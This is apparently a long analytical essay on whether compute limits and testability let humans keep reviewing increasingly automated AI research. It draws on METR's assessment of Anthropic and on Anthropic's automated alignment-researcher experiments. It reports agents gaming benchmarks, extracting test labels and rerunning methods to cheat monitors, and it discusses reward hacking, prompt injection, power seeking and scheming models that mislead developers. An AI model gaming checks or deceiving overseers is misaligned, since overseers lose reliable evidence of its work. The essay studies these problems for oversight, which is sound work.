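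The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI split its compute in 2024, with a third as much going to research as to training, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. As they warn, this especially weakens the frontier version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Once the regression controls for training compute, the ratio of research compute to staff varies only with the number of staff. An estimate near zero then shows little more than that headcount did not respond much to relative prices.

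The raw-compute result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, the elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the estimates as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity above 1 indicates substitutes and one below 1 indicates complements. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300. The same 27 observations are therefore compatible with no ceiling, a very high one, or no gain from extra labour. The newest modelling, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), notes that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but leaves the question to future research.

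### Whether small experiments are enough

How much compute limits research may depend on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a tenth of the size is nearly as informative as the full-size one, a lab can run ten times as many on the same chips, and compute is much less of a constraint. Davidson adds that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't.

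One reply is that only experiments near frontier scale matter. Davidson answers that if these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, because their number fell as training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports on a study in which Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab divided past advances into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, helps only with a lot of compute. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew.

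The team then tested several advances on a cut-down version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. They measured how much extra compute the model would have needed to do equally well without each one. Together, three advances that work at small scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. In published estimates, the large compute-dependent advances reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, and Josephson suggests that these advances may account for around 99% of the total gains.

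That figure is limited evidence about future advances, because nearly all of the large gains he found came from a single success, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and its derivatives. The team classified the advances partly from the literature, without testing each at several scales, and left out post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. Post-training often involves many experiments on smaller models, so the limit may be much looser there.

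Josephson also has a good response to Davidson's point about the past decade, which is that what counts as a small experiment has changed. A test on a few hundred advanced chips is small compared with a frontier training run, but it would have been huge a few years ago. Labs may have been able to do without frontier-sized experiments only because their medium-sized ones kept growing. On the other hand, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips, so a lab short of compute can still make a lot of progress with clever algorithms.

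Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the further difficulty for Davidson that algorithmic progress may have looked steady only because training runs kept growing. In the experiments it describes, the transformer used compute about 6 times as efficiently as the LSTM, an older type of language model, at one small scale and 26 times as efficiently at a scale 30 times larger. Extrapolated to frontier scale, the total gain of modern methods over the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which researchers found years ago. If the extrapolation is right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from old ones that yield larger gains as companies spend more on training.

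That condition is very uncertain, since the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Better data could also explain a lot of the progress, and data may be easier to improve without larger training runs. But people who train frontier models do complain about small tests. Epoch's newsletter cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on how many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. METR (2026) raises a similar concern that automated researchers in particular may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier.

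In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a defender of the compute argument accepts its implication that, past a certain point, an experiment ten times smaller teaches researchers ten times less. Chan and colleagues think the question is open. The limited data they cite suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. But in some cases researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and further research might make them better at it.

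Davidson's last reply, which he ranks as roughly the most important, is that a lab needs only one workable route to progress. The formula assumes that a shortage of either compute or labour holds back progress, but if large experiments are too expensive, AI researchers could improve their data, the software around existing models, or the design of small tests. The reply is reasonable, though it would be more convincing if he showed that one of these routes could yield enough progress.

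### Steps that have to happen in order

Even with plenty of chips, some research has to wait for other research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard models of automated research ignore this and assume that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any period, however short. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

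AI research faces two such limits. Some of the computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI systems should be much better at this than people because they can share code and logs immediately, but Trammell expects that advantage to produce a large one-time gain.

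The outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing up work improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research labour, standard predictions of an explosion hold. If they improve more slowly than labour but still faster than the technology they help develop, the explosion comes later and builds more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, automation can raise the rate of growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which will happen, since hardly anyone has studied it. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when the extra agents stop helping.

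These limits mainly restrict the gains from adding researchers, and Trammell agrees that better judgement could speed up research in other ways. Davidson, for instance, expects smarter researchers to abandon unpromising experiments early. That would shorten the queue of experiments, although researchers would still have to wait for the promising ones.

The time it takes to build a new model sets another limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI development with a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. It measures how much further improvement each small improvement produces in the next development cycle, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes 26 weeks, a small gain can at most double every 26 weeks, however much research the lab does in between. To go faster, the lab has to shorten the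 cycle or increase the number.

### From slower research to adequate review

If the sceptics are right that compute limits the speed of research, it also limits how much people have to review, because fewer experiments produce fewer results. The argument's connection to oversight depends on this inference, which is weaker than it looks.

The lab in the earlier example makes 400 consequential changes a week and has 40 reviewers, who can just about check them all. If its labour grows tenfold and its experiment compute stays the same, the formula gives between 2.3 and 3.2 times today's pace of research for every value of *ρ* in the table. Assuming that changes increase in line with that pace, the lab would need between about 92 and 126 reviewers. It would therefore be at least 52 reviewers short whichever of these values is right, and the choice between them changes the shortfall by at most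 34.

The lab was already at full capacity, so any increase would have been too much. A ceiling of 4 means the lab must eventually quadruple its capacity, through extra staff or better tools. A ceiling of 32 means it must find the equivalent of 1,280 reviewers.

Still, reviewers are much better off if research speed has a fixed ceiling than if it can keep rising without limit. Suppose labour grows tenfold every year and *ρ* is −0.2. Research speeds up 2.8-fold in the first year, 2.2-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third, whereas without a ceiling it would speed up 3.2-fold every year. But the ceiling helps least in the first year, when reviewers face the biggest jump. It also rises as the company buys chips. In the simple version of the formula, doubling experiment compute doubles the ceiling.

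Defenders of the compute argument don't claim that research will stay slow enough for reviewers to keep up. Epoch AI's newsletter, which predicts strong bottlenecks, says AI progress would definitely speed up if AI automated the research, and gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Davidson puts the chance of an equally large increase, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%. These estimates are closer than the arguments behind them suggest, and both concern an acceleration far greater than the one at which the lab in the example runs out of reviewers. METR estimates that Anthropic's models already improve about twice as fast as they used to, and a speedup of that size would be enough for the lab to run out.

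The number of changes does not have to track the pace of research either. With *ρ* at −0.2, a lab that multiplies its labour by a hundred gets six times the progress, so each unit of progress takes about 17 times as much AI work. Some of that work will be discarded ideas that nobody needs to check, but some will be code, data and unusually intricate experimental designs, which could take reviewers longer to understand. If labs get round the compute limit by running many small experiments, as Davidson expects, they will also produce more results from the same chips, so a shortage of compute will do less to limit the reviewers' workload.

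Much consequential work needs hardly any compute for experiments. For example, an agent can change a permission, a monitoring tool or the code that grades a model's answers without a large training run. Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic even though the company's experiments were already competing for scarce chips. The AI tools that help reviewers also need chips, so a shortage may force a company to choose between running another experiment and another check.

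Limits on compute do give reviewers time. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, during which reviewers could look for errors in the code and data that went into it. But three months is about as long as the 13-week interval in the earlier example, where about 46% of errors still reached the next model. Companies may also avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training.

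The company decides whether anyone uses the time spent waiting for compute to review results. Burtsev lists both human review and experimental capacity among the bottlenecks that can tighten as research speeds up. Either would slow a lab down, but only a review bottleneck makes an agent wait for a person to check its work. An agent waiting for chips can carry on as soon as some are free, even if nobody has understood its last result.

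## Whether AI research is already speeding up despite these limits

If scarce compute left almost no room for AI research to speed up, better AI tools would hardly change how quickly models improve. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far on whether they do, and Cotra's extrapolation starts from it. METR estimates that the pace has doubled, mostly because of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the view that compute already prevents any large speedup, but it doesn't show how large the speedup could become.

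### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, they had test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases withheld data.

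The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The newer rate is 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, puts the newer rate at 29 points a year, which implies an older rate of about 15.

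METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear test of success, about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

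The estimate depends a lot on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR gives two possible explanations for that drop. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case a real acceleration could be missing from the rivals' scores.

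Adding three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, raises the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. The unreleased models also make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old speed, which someone could still argue from the public models alone. dprkay gets a good fit from a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Only the steeper trend is a reason to expect faster progress from now on, because such a jump might never happen again.

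### Why METR thinks AI is responsible

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power, which would be the simplest explanation, did not cause the acceleration in progress. Anthropic is using more compute, but its training compute was already growing during the slower period, so only faster growth could explain the change.

Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

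If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or about 0.7, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues also arrive at 1.7. The figure depends on the 80%, a guess that METR reached partly by ruling out other causes. That guess could be wrong if there was a cause nobody thought of, or if the effects of a cause from late 2025 lasted longer than METR supposed.

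METR also asked people at Anthropic. In informal Slack polls, staff reported a twelvefold speedup with the most capable internal model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) points out that this is double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gives the polls very little weight because people answered without much effort and because a faster individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips or for a colleague to review the code.

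In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping human researchers, and that it does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But an Associated Press story on KSL reports that the researchers also described "signs of life", or hints that such contributions could come soon.

METR also looked for the bottlenecks that the compute argument predicts. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This finding bears more directly on the compute argument than any other part of the assessment, but it is also one of the least secure. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

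### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR concedes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

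Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would damage Anthropic commercially and show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious if acceleration is dangerous. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it also had a commercial interest in what people believed about its progress.

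Even with all the evidence available, the index would have problems. It covers tasks that are easy to verify, and models may be improving less on work where success is hard to define, such as deciding which research to pursue. The baseline may also be too low, because METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic gained 15 points a year in that period but would normally have gained 20. A rate of 29 points a year would then be 1.9 times the baseline but only about 1.5 times the normal rate.

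METR could also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its caveats, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, include signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and evidence that the index has sometimes understated how quickly the models' real-world impact was growing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models from later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

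### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic formally defines dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the definition and traces how the company has applied it. Anthropic would reach the policy's threshold for automated research if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its baseline rate.

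The second way requires progress at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it ever sustained without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy states that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

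Anthropic's policy sets a harder test than the comparison behind METR's figure of 1.9. METR compared recent progress with one period in Anthropic's history, while the policy also requires a comparison with the period of fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. If METR's baseline period was unusually slow, Anthropic could have doubled its pace by METR's measure and still fallen short of its own threshold.

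The acceleration route covers a gap that METR found in Anthropic's earlier reasoning. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, it objected that the argument missed the possibility of research speeding up a lot before AI could do all of it. Anthropic discussed this possibility in its August risk report, but told the public less than it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was just below 2, and that this was more likely too high than too low, although a true factor above 2 was plausible.

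METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the models had not. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which is so close to 2 that the data could hardly settle whether the true factor was below 2. The public wording is therefore misleading, even if it was literally true.

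In later statements, Anthropic came closer to saying it had met the threshold. In September, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October, and a week later amended it to say that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not believe that this model had met the threshold, but called its assessment uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

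The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single released model and the other is about where the company's research is heading, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it either observes or expects. An expectation is harder for outsiders to test than a trend in scores. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't say which models Anthropic means, how much it expects them to speed up research or by what date, and that Anthropic redacted some of its own forecasts for future models. Cotra goes further than Anthropic and thinks, based on METR's report and the policy, that the company has already crossed the threshold.

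Forecasts are still worth using because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. A company that waits for the scores before adding reviewers will therefore add them too late. The original prospectus warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and the first amendment acknowledged that this had already happened at least once.

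### Weak and strong recursion

Some sceptics accept most of METR's findings but dispute what people infer from them. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his personal views, responded to the report the following week in Hyperdimensional. He calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for building more railways. Recursion is strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor without people. Ball thinks Anthropic and OpenAI provide ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

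Ball asks who specifies the tasks that METR calls "well-specified", and suspects that it is usually human researchers working towards goals set by managers. But the phrase describes the tasks METR used to judge how good the models are, not how Anthropic organised the research that improved them. A fully automated lab could also make models that do better on those tasks. Ball's conclusion is still right, but for a different reason. METR's interviews found AI mainly assisting people.

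The distinction is useful for oversight because in weak recursion a person still chooses the work and can decline to use the result. But that person may not understand the result or have time to check it. Ball wants human control of AI development to be more than nominal, and he supports placing outside evaluators inside the largest companies. He also warns that weak recursion could produce faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen.

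His other objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but AI companies also use inference compute, which runs trained models. Anthropic's models use inference compute to write code, design experiments and generate training data, and Ball says every frontier lab has enormously increased its use of inference compute since METR's baseline period.

METR could still be right to credit AI, because automated researchers run on inference compute and buying more of it is one way to add more of them. But part of the acceleration seems to depend on spending, and Anthropic might have to keep raising its spending to sustain it. Ball mentions two other sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Between them, they object that the public report lacks rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its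 models' capabilities.

### How AI does on real research tasks

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also written after METR's report, makes a different complaint, that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in actual research. From data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a person would need. His estimate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capability index and METR's benchmark tasks are 41 and 33 times as long.

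Some of that gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even if specialists are ten times faster, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long. Naam also finds that the length of task at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation from METR's chart would predict. OpenAI published the first of this data in September, before METR's report, and extended it in November. Google's data covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

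Naam's evidence is a strong objection to forecasts that AI will soon run research projects unaided, but a weaker one to METR's doubling. If a researcher can hand over dozens of 16-minute jobs a day, AI could speed up research a lot without being able to manage a week-long project. But AI fails at one in five of even these short jobs, and someone has to find the failures, so checking takes up part of the time saved.

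Naam also argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. That would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined, since a company starting from behind can borrow ideas others have already tested. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in inputs such as spending apparently explains much of the acceleration, though they don't settle how large AI's share was. He thinks it is irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the evidence while announcing that AI may soon double its pace of progress.

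### What a doubling shows about bottlenecks

A doubling is too small to refute most versions of the compute argument. On Cotra's reasoning, a doubling of the overall pace means that algorithmic progress is roughly three times as fast. If experiment compute grew no faster than before, this would rule out the lowest ceilings that economists' estimates imply, which are around 2, but not a ceiling of 4 or 32. METR's failure to find a bottleneck in the next 12 months wouldn't rule out those higher ceilings either, because a lab can speed up for some time before it gets near a ceiling.

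It also doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. If Anthropic's models gained 29 points this year and 29 again next year, its research would be twice as fast as it used to be but no longer accelerating. One year and three unreleased models are too little evidence to tell whether the rate will keep rising.

In principle, one could work out the ceiling from how much more productive researchers have become. With the formula and equal weights used earlier, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour if there is no ceiling and about 12 times if the ceiling is 32. But the only public figure for productivity comes from the Slack polls, which aren't reliable enough to distinguish between nine and 12.

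A better measurement would change AI labour and experiment compute separately. Anthropic could give some research teams twice as many AI agents and others twice as many chips for experiments, keep the other input unchanged for each group, and compare how much the groups improve their algorithms over a few months. Suppose AI has already multiplied research labour by ten. If there is no ceiling, the formula predicts a gain of about 41% for both groups. If the ceiling is 4, it predicts about 16% for the teams with more agents and 65% for the teams with more chips. Anthropic could publish the two measured gains without revealing the methods that produced them.

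## The argument that research results can be tested

Scarce chips may slow research down, but they don't make its results easier to understand. The argument from testing is that people don't have to understand all of those results, because a reviewer can use an independent test to check that a result works without following how an AI system found it.

Checking a result also often takes much less work than discovering it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Parts of AI research work the same way. An agent may try hundreds of ways to make training code run faster, but its supervisor only has to time the fastest version and see whether it still passes the correctness checks.

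Testing could save reviewers a lot of time. The 40 reviewers in the earlier example can check 400 changes a week at three hours each. If a test cut the time to half an hour, they could check 2,400. But if a fifth of the changes can't be tested and still take three hours each, they could check only 1,200. Even if the tests took no time, the reviewers could check no more than 2,000, because the untestable fifth would fill all their hours. So the argument depends on how much of the research can be tested, and on whether the tests measure what reviewers need to know.

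### Research that people can check

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, so mistakes in it could be especially serious. Joe Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides this research by how people can evaluate it. They can check some of it by experiment and some by formal methods, such as mathematical proof. For the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, reviewers can only think and argue about the ideas.

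Carlsmith's division depends on whether people can check an idea mathematically or test it, not on how much original thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. An overall strategy for making superintelligence safe would be conceptual research if nobody could test it before relying on it.

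Carlsmith is optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or proof, mainly because scientists have a good record of evaluating such work. Experiments have settled many disputes in physics and biology, and mathematicians are fairly good at judging whether a proof is correct, even without a computer. Fields that lack these checks make slower progress. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments and have to rely on existing data.

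Alignment researchers can test their results more easily than most scientists can. They can run a model as often as they like, change its training and look at its internal workings, and unlike biologists, they don't have to wait for cells to grow. Many of their experiments also need less compute than experiments on making models more capable. In one study that Carlsmith mentions, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Others can check this result by repeating the training. Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want to automate biology or AI research need some way to tell good work from bad.

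Carlsmith is much less confident about conceptual research. Philosophers and people who try to predict the distant future still disagree about a lot, so their approval is weak evidence that an AI system's answer is right. The problem also affects research that people can test, because somebody has to combine many results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Carlsmith accepts that this is partly conceptual work. If a bad idea ruins a training run, the company can try again, but a mistake in a safety case may be hard to undo because it could lead the company to deploy a dangerous system.

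He hopes that people can automate the testable research first, do a lot of it, and use what they learn to evaluate the rest. Two experiments Anthropic published in 2026 show how well the first step is going.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to automate research on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only guidance from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI systems with more knowledge than the people supervising them.

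Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the teacher was a language model with about half a billion parameters and the student had about four billion. On the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the challenge was to use those labels to train the student to predict more accurately than the teacher.

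The team measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

*PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)*

The ceiling is the score the student would reach with correct labels. For example, if the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student that was right 75% of the time would have a PGR of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

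Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The researchers had given each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

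The comparison was uneven, since the humans were tuning existing methods and the agents were free to invent new ones, but it does support the argument that results can be tested. The team kept the correct labels out of the agents' environment and scored their answers on a separate server, so it could measure how well a method did without going back through 800 hours of research. That separation may not be completely secure, since Anthropic later reported that Claude can cheat by extracting test labels from a remote server.

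The results transferred less well. The best method reached 0.94 on a set of maths problems and 0.47 on a set of coding problems, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but did worse than the weak teacher on code. The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The team suspects it set up the trial badly. It also says the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

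The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Another, which was supposed to predict whether code was correct, ran the code instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting how often agents could submit answers helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Scores didn't distinguish discoveries from loopholes, so somebody had to look at the methods as well as the results. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from thinking of ideas to evaluating them.

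### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes the second experiment, which Anthropic published in August. This time the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single advanced chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They made more than 150 attempts on all but one of the behaviours.

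The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The average was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero. Chen and colleagues report these results for the winning methods:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
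| Deception | States something it has internally represented as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
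| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents' methods transferred much better than in April. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The methods also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

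The test of whether a method preserved the model's general abilities was weaker than it sounds, because the evaluator rejected a method only if the drop was clearly larger than chance could explain. Given the number of questions, a method could lower a score by around 11 points and still pass. All ten winning methods passed, though they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

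They also asked 28 researchers, who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, beat the best human one. For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

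The second comparison makes the difference look bigger than it was. The 85% is Claude's average over several runs, while the 20% is the average for the six researchers who worked on deception. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison either, because the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them. Claude made more than 150 attempts at deception and saw a score after each one. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might well have fixed the problem. Picking the best of many attempts also rewards luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was.

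A further trial came closer to what automated AI research would involve. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, had to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution needed only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But these scores cover only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

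In the experiment, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, and an AI monitor read the code for each one before it ran. People chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. Their workload therefore grew with the number of benchmarks rather than the number of methods, and the argument from testing depends on this. A second monitor found cheating in 39 cases, mostly agents rerunning a method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that new or rare failures may have no benchmark.

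### Why good scores can mislead

Chen and colleagues chose problems with objective benchmarks partly because of a paper from three months earlier, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper argues that automated alignment research could convince a developer that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

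Their argument starts from the developer's need to know how likely it is that the next model is scheming, meaning that it is covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how well the results predict what the model would do when the stakes are real.

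Bowkis and colleagues call that judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, or a fuzzy task for short, because it has no clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors in it. It's also hard to write down criteria for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people do that reliably, so it isn't a concern. Researchers can measure exactly how often a model lies in a test and still misinterpret the result.

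Scientists have long made mistakes like this. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's special relativity undermined it. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their theories. A developer that overestimates a model's safety, however, may deploy it before anyone notices the error, and may not get the chance to correct it.

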